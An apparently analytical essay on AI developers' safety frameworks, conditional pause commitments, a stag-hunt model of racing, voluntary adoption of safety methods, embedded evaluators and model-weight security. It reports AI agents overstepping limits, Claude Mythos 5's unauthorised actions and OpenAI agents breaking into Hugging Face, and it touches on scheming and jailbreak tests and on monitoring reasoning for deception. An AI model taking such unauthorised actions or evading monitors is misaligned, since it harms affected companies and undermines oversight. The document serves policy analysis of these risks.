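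A coordinated slowdown would directly address the problem in the paper's introduction, because it would restrain the incautious developer as well as the careful ones. But while testing is voluntary, the developer that most needs it can decline. Industry funding would help the watchdog hire experts, but it could also make it dependent on the companies it checks. An American body would also have little direct power over a developer in a country that didn't cooperate.

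It is also unclear how far Hassabis's proposal commits Google. The DeepMind Institute, which Google launched in September 2026, republished his essay with a notice that its essays reflect their authors' ideas and aren't Google's official view. Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, described the institute as a forum for researchers inside and outside the company. Its leaders think that AGI's problems need answers from governments, the social sciences and the humanities as well as from engineers, according to Infobae's *Google lanza el Instituto DeepMind para debatir sobre el futuro* (2026).

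Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, two of the 2025 paper's authors, also wrote for the institute. They argue that developers should preserve the ability to read an AI system's written reasoning, because people can monitor it for scheming and deception. Google DeepMind can do this for its own models. But if a design with unreadable reasoning worked better, any developer that kept its models' reasoning readable would be at a disadvantage to rivals that did not.

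## What happens to a developer's commitments when rivals make none?

A developer that accepts a slower or weaker model for safety must decide whether it will still do so when its rivals don't. Companies answer this question in advance mainly in their safety frameworks.

These frameworks consist of if-then rules. The developer describes a dangerous capability, such as giving a science student serious help with a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards a model with that capability would need. It tests its models as they improve. Once a model has that capability, the developer must have the safeguards in place before going further, and a strict framework requires it to stop if they aren't ready.

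Stopping is the most burdensome commitment in a developer's safety plan. A *unilateral commitment* is a promise to stop regardless of what rivals do. How strongly a *rival-conditional commitment* binds a developer depends on how other developers behave. Anthropic's commitment once looked unilateral and is now openly rival-conditional.

### What Anthropic promised before 2026

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required higher levels for more dangerous capabilities. In the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly" required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their capabilities advanced faster than its safety procedures.

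Anthropic's safety policy included an exception from the start, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. The second version broadened the exception considerably, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

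The promise was always conditional in principle, but many people took it as binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps its reasoning that the risk to society depends on every developer's actions. If one company paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation hadn't yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

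The company separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, because it can't promise to follow the industry recommendations if its rivals don't.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as today's ASL-3 | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
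| Replacing the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind | Apply ASL-3 safeguards to more uses, and brief policymakers on the worst threats | Make the same case for well-funded teams, probably with security against theft by states |
| Acting with enough access and independence to sabotage something important | Publish what the models can do, how they behave and how Anthropic monitors them | Make a strong case that AI won't commit sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe |
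| Automating AI research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test alignment and publish the results with outside review | Make a strong case that neither states, employees nor the AI itself will cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic expects to meet the recommendations on known weapons and sabotage even if its rivals make no commitments, but it does not guarantee this. The gap between the recommendations and Anthropic's plan is much wider for automated research, where the recommendation covers misuse by the company's own chief executive, while the plan consists mostly of projects and reports.

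Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell short of that threshold, but added that this was becoming harder to conclude with confidence. Two weeks later, when the commitment was about to apply, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic did publish a report on the model's potential for sabotage, so it hadn't simply avoided the subject.

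### What still applies whatever rivals do

In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic's main unconditional commitments are to:

- keep safeguards against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as ASL-3;
- publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering public models and the riskiest internal ones, and admit when a model poses a significant risk even if rivals' models are just as dangerous;
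- explain how its models compare with competitors' if it uses their behaviour to justify going ahead when the risk across the industry is high;
- get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, if that comparison plays a major part in the decision;
- obtain an outside review if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information;
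- protect staff who report violations, and commission a yearly outside check that it has followed its main procedures.

Anthropic also has to maintain a public roadmap of safety goals, although it isn't bound to reach them. Such goals can still produce results. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological safeguards in October, almost three months early.

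Most of these are commitments to explain a decision, get it approved or have it checked. They make it harder to take a dangerous step quietly, but they don't rule it out. Williams and Freund also find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it couldn't meet even its unconditional commitments. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust, as long as Anthropic publishes the new version by the day it takes effect. The policy has had five versions since February.

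### The three clauses about competitors

The promises to delay are now in "Appendix A: Commitments Related to Competitors". Two of the three clauses apply only to *highly capable* models, those past the threshold for automating AI research. A model meets this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if AI progress had doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looked set to accelerate further. Doubling is a high bar because if progress had been equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power each year, it would have to reach about 81-fold.

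**Anthropic is in the lead.** This clause applies if Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It then has to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment until it can. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so the clause does not require it to fall behind. In the hypothetical race, a leader with a three-month advantage and four months of testing to do could stop testing before it had finished.

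**Competitors have strong safety measures.** This case applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and delay until it does. The condition is hard to meet because it covers every such competitor. If there are four, and Anthropic has an independent 80% chance of getting good enough evidence about each, it has only a 41% chance of getting it for all four.

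Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up if strong evidence shows that a rival's safeguard is significantly better and Anthropic could introduce it at a similar or lower cost. This also applies to less capable models, and catching up doesn't necessarily involve any delay.

None of the clauses requires a delay when the race is close and one serious competitor is careless, which is the situation that worries people most. Anthropic wrote that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, and since April the policy has made explicit that it is free to pause. A rival can't count on a pause, because Anthropic is equally free to continue.

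### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind handle the same problem

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework keeps a structure closer to Anthropic's old one. OpenAI may lower its safeguard requirements for a dangerous capability if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a system with a comparable capability and without comparable safeguards, and if it judges that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information to show that it is.

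Google DeepMind was vaguer in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework. It said that some safeguards benefit society much less unless all relevant developers use them, and it recommended these safeguards to the whole industry. Its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (2025) |
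|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the rivals? | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| On what evidence? | Clear evidence of a lead, or strong evidence that all relevant rivals are careful | Rigorous confirmation that a rival lacks comparable safeguards | No stated standard |
| What changes? | Anthropic becomes obliged to delay if its own safeguards fall short | OpenAI may lower its safeguards for one capability | Google DeepMind may not adopt some protocols |
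| What limits the decision? | Published comparison, plus board and trust approval if it matters a lot | No meaningful rise in overall risk, public notice, and more protection than the rival | No stated limits |

In every case, the company that would benefit from a looser rule decides whether the condition holds. The big difference is that OpenAI's safeguards stay in place if it is unsure about a rival, whereas Anthropic's duty to delay never starts if it is unsure. Williams and Freund describe the same reversal between versions of Anthropic's policy. The earlier version started from strong future safeguards and allowed exceptions, while the current one starts from weaker safeguards and adds to them if other developers do.

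OpenAI's rule has a different weakness, which is that one careless developer could lead the others to weaken their safeguards almost to its level without anyone breaking a promise. Suppose three companies' safeguards score 10, 10 and 4, and the two careful companies both use an exception like OpenAI's. Each could drop to 5 and still be more protective than the third. The condition about overall risk ought to prevent this, but each company assesses its own reduction, which may look small given what is already available elsewhere.

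### Two companies that would both rather wait

Suppose companies A and B can each either continue or hold back for three months to finish their safeguards. Both companies would most like both to hold back. The worst outcome for either is to hold back alone, because the danger remains and the rival takes the lead. The table lists A's payoff first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B holds back | B continues |
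|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A continues** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A is sure B will hold back, A prefers to hold back too, because 4 is more than 3. If A is sure B will continue, A prefers to continue, because 2 is more than 0. Both outcomes are therefore stable, even though holding back together is twice as good for each company. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

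Holding back is better for A if the chance that B also holds back is above two-thirds. If *p* is that chance, holding back is worth 4*p* to A and continuing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*).

If each company promises only to hold back when the other does, both can continue forever without breaking their word, because neither has met the other's condition. The promises help only if something starts the pause for both at once and lets each see that the other has stopped. The pause can also fail if a company requires too much evidence. If A thinks there is an 80% chance that B is holding back, A should hold back as well, because its expected payoff is 3.2, against 2.8 for continuing. But if A's policy requires 90% confidence, A continues, B notices, and the pause collapses. A policy of holding back unless there was strong evidence that B was being careless would have kept both holding back.

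In this game, if A makes a credible unilateral commitment to hold back, B's best reply is to hold back too. This fits the economic models discussed earlier, in which rivals slow down when a company convincingly commits to moving slowly.

The result changes if winning alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Each company then continues no matter what the other does, and a unilateral promise by A only gives B the lead. Conditional promises don't help either, unless they are enforceable. Much of the argument over Anthropic's policy is about which of these games the companies are playing.

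### Is a lone pause worse than none?

Anthropic's case is strongest if it would lose most of its influence by pausing. By the earlier arithmetic, the overall risk would fall slightly if the only careful company stopped. A lone pause therefore makes the world less safe only if Anthropic was making its rivals safer, or if its departure makes them less safe. Anthropic asserts this in its policy but doesn't estimate the effect.

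Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has given a fuller defence. One of his arguments, as Williams and Freund report it, is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because reaching one could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. This could give the public a misleading picture. The difficulty over Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much room for judgement there was. He also argued that no one can currently meet some of the higher security standards, and that sufficient regulation didn't look likely. He had hoped that governments would find it easier to require safeguards that many companies already used voluntarily, which doesn't depend on any company's promise being ironclad.

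These are good arguments against promises a company will abandon under pressure, but weaker ones against all unilateral promises. Williams and Freund suggest several that Anthropic could have kept, such as minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys any model above a certain capability.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep its old commitments. He still thought it had broken promises that people relied on, and that this made it harder for developers to trust each other and for developers and governments to trust each other. In the two-company game, a broken promise lowers *p*, because a company that needs to be two-thirds sure of its rival has less reason to be sure after watching the most safety-minded developer change its rules.

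By Williams and Freund's count, 11 other companies adopted frameworks after Anthropic did, and many modelled theirs on Anthropic's. Those companies may now cite Anthropic's reasoning to weaken their own promises without adding anything like the Risk Reports. Google DeepMind's 2025 wording had already made its safeguards depend on other developers, but Anthropic had been the main example of a company that didn't do this.

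Losing the pause commitment also removes a possible warning to politicians and rivals. If Anthropic had stopped because it couldn't make its models safe, they would have had to take notice. A report concluding that the risk is unacceptably high probably wouldn't have the same effect if Anthropic published it while deciding to continue.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and preferred an open change to a promise it would evade. Their support was conditional on Anthropic pushing harder for regulation, as its own logic requires if the problem is one of collective action. Amodei's later proposals for binding federal law largely meet that condition.

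Rivals have been slow to accept the conditional offer. In June 2026, when Anthropic called for the option of a coordinated pause, OpenAI was arguing that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must determine the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. That is a reasonable view of who should have authority over the industry, but it leaves Anthropic without a partner until governments act.

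### The MisAnthropic Statement

The harshest public criticism came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, said that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". At least 80 prominent people had signed it by then, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). The signatories included the AI safety researcher Nate Soares and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

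The center accused Anthropic of warning about AI systems improving themselves while presenting this to investors as an advantage, and of dropping its unilateral commitments to pause (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*). It also accused the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills, which Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* identified as bills in California and New York.

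Anthropic's share prospectus supports the first charge. According to Mint, the company described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next, potentially giving the company a competitive edge. The second charge is accurate about the pause, but the signatories' claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly" is hard to reconcile with the published rewrite, which explained the company's reasons.

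The signatories didn't say what Anthropic should do about rivals that continue developing AI. A coalition that includes people who want AI to go faster could hardly have agreed on that. The signatories also asked whether the company is safe, whereas Anthropic's conditional commitments depend on whether the world would be safer without it. Anthropic could be unsafe even if the world would be no safer without it, and it is supposed to say in its Risk Reports when a model is dangerous by the signatories' standard.

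Anthropic didn't immediately respond to The National's request for comment. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei gave the company's general answer but didn't reply point by point. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first and because its benefits are so large. His position was still compatible with the slower pace he had been calling for.

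### Pauses that no framework required

Anthropic and OpenAI each held back several times in 2026 without a promise from the other. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic suspended training of some unreleased models for several weeks after incidents that included unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work until their teams met set security criteria, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. By late November Anthropic had postponed its next training run and, as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic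 is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, paused the general release of new advanced models.

These episodes suggest that a company can slow down somewhat on its own, though they lasted only weeks or a few months and the companies kept other work going. In what seems to have been the longest, Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei thought this had probably used up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. That is roughly what the first clause of Appendix A would ask for, but a highly capable model might need much longer.

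Outsiders also have trouble confirming such pauses. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the postponed training run or will see the run begin. The delay is probably real, because the prospectus filed in October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and false statements to investors carry legal risk. But a rival deciding whether to pause too would need to know what had stopped, what was continuing and when the pause would end.

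Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The company's embedded evaluators could make a future pause more credible if they were free to report when the pause started and what it covered.

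## Do other developers take up safety methods by choice?

Anthropic's race to the top and OpenAI's promise to share its results both depend on rivals voluntarily copying good practice. Developers have copied each other a good deal, but how far a practice spreads seems to depend mostly on how much it benefits the company that adopts it.

### Methods that make products better

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the clearest example of a safety method that other developers adopted by choice. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version, partly out of concern for safety. People compare two attempts by an AI system at a task and choose the better one. A separate model learns to predict their choices, and the system trains to score well with that model. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, without anyone writing a formula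 for a backflip.

Other developers adopted the method once it helped sell products. In 2022 OpenAI's researchers reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with it to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Without it, a rival would have needed a far larger model to satisfy the same customers, and might still have failed. Anthropic, Google and Meta later used versions of the method in their assistants.

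Models trained with this safety method did worse on some standard language tests, but OpenAI's researchers recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary text back into the training. The remaining drawbacks were small compared with the benefits, so other developers didn't need a law or agreement to make them adopt it.

This is weak evidence that rivals will adopt whatever method replaces this technique for systems much smarter than people, because the new method may not improve a chatbot. A company can also use the technique without aiming for safety, for example by rewarding answers that flatter the customer.

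Tests for dangerous capabilities have spread much less. They take up experts' time and can delay a launch, and ordinary users don't notice them. Mreža's *Ocjene sigurnosti umjetne inteligencije vodećih tvrtki* reports that in a 2025 assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported any testing for high-risk capabilities such as help with biological or cyber terrorism. Even those three often gave no clear rationale for their tests. Other companies may have tested in private, but rivals and regulators can't rely on unreported tests.

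Developers can make testing cheaper for each other by giving away their tools. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, open-source software in which one AI model tests a second through simulated conversations and a third scores the second model's behaviour. A small developer can use Petri instead of building its own tool. But when a test finds a serious problem, the resulting delay costs much more than the software, and free tools don't shorten it.

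### Testing a competitor's models

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, as OpenAI explained in *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*, and both published the results. They relaxed some of the safeguards around the models so that these wouldn't interfere with the tests.

Neither company's models did clearly better overall. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reported that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, two models trained to reason at length, at least as well aligned as its own models overall. Anthropic was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially their willingness to help with misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude 4 models were good at respecting the order of priority among instructions but weaker against *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to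 get around a model's training. The Claude models did especially well on some tests for scheming and especially badly on others.

The exercise was useful to each company because a competitor's tests can find flaws that a company's own tests miss. Anthropic argued, in a passage quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, that designing a realistic test involves so many choices that no single team can explore them all. The exercise was also fairly low-risk, because the models were already on the market and a bad result couldn't delay their launch. Nobody has shown that two companies would give each other the same access to a model before its release, when the results would matter most and the secrets would be worth more.

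### Published safety frameworks

Many more developers have adopted safety frameworks than have tested competitors' models. Eleven companies adopted a framework after Anthropic did, with its policy as a model to copy. This is only partial evidence for the race to the top, because governments also influenced the companies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

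METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, maintains a comparison of the components that the frameworks share. Their common if-then format makes companies easier to compare, but their promises can still differ in strength because each company sets its own thresholds and, as the exceptions for competitors show, its own reasons for relaxing them.

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index grades companies on more than the text of their safety frameworks. Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies using public data and information the companies supplied, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The six areas were risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The grades below come from 민 (2026), *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴*.

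| Place | Company | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic | C+ |
| 2–3 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind | C |
| 4 | Meta | D+ |
| 5–6 | Z.ai and Alibaba | Between D+ and F |
| 7 | xAI | F |
| 8 | DeepSeek | F |
| 9 | Mistral | F |

NDTV ranks DeepSeek both fifth and eighth, but only eighth matches its grade. No company earned an A in any area, and the reviewers called the industry's efforts against existential threats "entirely inadequate". Anthropic and OpenAI had the same overall grades in the 2025 edition that Mreža described.

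Signing a promise seems to have made little difference among the lowest-graded companies. Mistral and xAI were among the 16 companies that signed in Seoul, and both got an F two years later.

Some of these low grades may reflect missing information as much as carelessness, because Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't answer the institute's survey and reviewers can't give credit for precautions they don't know about. Mistral said the index didn't suit its approach of releasing models that users can download and modify. In the earlier edition, the institute acknowledged that China's stricter national rules might explain why Chinese companies scored poorly on measures of self-governance. The institute also isn't neutral, since it organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Still, these points don't easily explain why the highest grade was only a C+.

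According to 민, the institute found that the four highest-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all recently weakened or abandoned red lines at which they had said they would stop. The institute feared that this would put pressure on other companies to lower their standards too, reversing the race to the top.

A company can avoid breaking its framework by rewriting it in time, so a good record of compliance may not mean much. Outsiders also have little evidence for judging compliance, because most of it is inside the company. METR had more access than most in 2026, when Anthropic gave it a private version of its August Risk Report and a large amount of internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought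 those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

METR also concluded that the public version of the report understated how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. Although METR measured something narrower, its estimate is uncomfortably close to the doubling in AI progress that is one of the triggers in Anthropic's policy, which is a good reason to have someone other than Anthropic take the measurement.

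### How much access outside evaluators get

Developers have used outside testers for years. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. In February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined a METR pilot on the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* records that each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning.

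*Embedded* evaluators work inside the company and are supposed to see much more. They can observe a model during training, talk to employees and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Amodei committed Anthropic to this in September 2026, and Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access".

Mowshowitz describes Altman's pledge as a response to Anthropic's, but OpenAI had other reasons to act. In July, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which caused public alarm. OpenAI also linked its programme to its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Anthropic's example may have influenced the form of the promise, but the order of events can't show how much.

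Anthropic and OpenAI became more cautious when they negotiated the details. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October the companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. They worried that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. One proposal would have stopped an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic said this description didn't fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

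On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The terms differ a lot, even among OpenAI's assessors.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Six weeks |
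| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected alignment tests |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings | Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
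| Redactions | Narrowly defined, and METR can question them publicly | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may ask to remove non-public information, and Transluce can disclose whether this affected its conclusions |

The details about METR come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and those about Apollo come from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Transluce set out its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, where it wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

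METR's work at OpenAI is also narrower than its work at Anthropic. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can choose what to investigate within the agreed limits. OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed a broader survey. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz thought its role looked more like contract work than an independent assessment. He welcomed the programme but pointed out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments.

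Other critics focused on the assessors' contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches it, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, so an employee with bad news might reasonably keep quiet.

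OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. This is partly fair, because Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027. Transluce will also publish which access requests OpenAI refused and give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But Altman had promised employee-like access in September without mentioning a pilot phase.

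Even good evaluators can miss a great deal in a short visit. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'. Greenblatt said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

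Anthropic's terms for METR are the best of these arrangements, but its other evaluators don't get them. Evaluators in its lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. That tier includes SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report.

Funding raises a separate problem. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, although developers give it free use of their models, and Transluce isn't taking payment for its pilot. By contrast, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, as Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). There won't be enough evaluators unless someone pays them, but a partner investing $1 billion has more reason than a charity to stay on good terms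 with the developer.

### What the redactions cost

Even when evaluators have good access, the public sees only what the company lets them publish. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that the redactions mattered, and list much of what was missing, which is far better than hiding the gaps.

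Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in comments quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He also noted that this review had begun well before the embedded programme and was separate from it.

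The second reason is serious because a rival deciding whether to slow down would like to see how fast Anthropic is moving and why, but the same information could help it speed up. An evaluator that both companies trust could tell each one whether the other was keeping its promises, without passing on the methods. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is unusually well placed to do this if the companies let it share that much.

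### The 2024 plan in retrospect

*Have we already lost?* (2026), a retrospective by a member of the AI safety community, describes how much people once hoped voluntary commitments would achieve. As the author understood it in 2024, the plan had three stages. Developers would first buy time, mainly through conditional safety commitments like Anthropic's. They would then use that time to get useful research from powerful but still manageable AI systems, perhaps enough to double or triple researchers' productivity. Finally, people would turn that research into technical and political solutions for superintelligence. The author thought that the last stage had received the least attention and that many people hoped to "wing it".

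The plan assumed that halting AI development was not feasible at the time, but that there might be enough political will for commitments that allowed a pause once the danger was clear. People therefore put a lot of effort into evaluations, to persuade others of the danger and to show when a commitment should take effect. They also invested heavily in Anthropic, as a place to pioneer such commitments and have a say in decisions.

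By early 2026 the author thought that many of the governance plans had failed, that the community had gone "all-in" on Anthropic and lost its independence, and that politics had become much less favourable. People had largely carried out the plan, so lack of effort doesn't explain its failures. The gradings and the weakened red lines support this judgement. The commitments got companies to write down what they would do, but gained much less time than the plan needed.

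The author still answered no to the title question, but thought that practical alignment work had gone better than expected, that Anthropic was more likely to gain and keep a lead, and that governments outside the United States might have more influence than previously thought. The post was written very quickly, and one commenter objected that it described one circle of researchers' plan, not the whole field's. It came out before Anthropic and OpenAI slowed some of their work and let embedded evaluators in, so the record of voluntary action now looks somewhat better.

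The strongest reply to the retrospective is that a voluntary practice can make it easier to introduce a compulsory one. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and lawmakers could ask for this more easily because several companies were already publishing such documents. Karnofsky had hoped the frameworks would have this effect. However, the law lets companies choose most of their own thresholds and safeguards, so regulators cannot use it to enforce a promise to pause that a company has already removed.

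## Can the most dangerous capabilities be kept from spreading?

Even if every frontier developer adopted a good safety method, it wouldn't bind a thief, a start-up founded next year, or someone who downloads a capable model and removes its safeguards. A dangerous capability can reach such people in five ways. They can steal the model's weights, learn the research ideas behind it, train another model on its answers, or work out independently how to build something similar. The developer can also publish the weights. The table shows who can act against each route.

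| Route | What a company can do alone | What needs a government | What nobody can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Limit access, isolate systems and watch for intruders | Help against the most capable states | The thief's copies |
| Leaked research ideas | Tell fewer people and publish less | Investigate and prosecute espionage | What somebody has learned |
| Distillation | Verify customers, spot bulk use and hide detailed reasoning | Impose sanctions, and let competitors legally compare records | Answers that others have already collected |
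| Independent rediscovery | Very little, beyond keeping the method secret | Control chips, perhaps by tracking them under an international deal | The knowledge that it can be done |
| Open-weight release | Decide about its own models | Regulate releases by developers within its reach | Every download |

### Theft and RAND's five security levels

Theft is the most damaging route because the thief gets the whole system at once. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported in September 2026 that hackers were increasingly targeting AI companies' models and source code, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

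The usual standard for judging defences is the set of five security levels (SLs) in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, an American research organisation. Each level is defined by the attackers it should usually stop. The report also identifies 38 methods of attack and estimates which attackers could carry out each one, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a co-author's security company.

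| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and company insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

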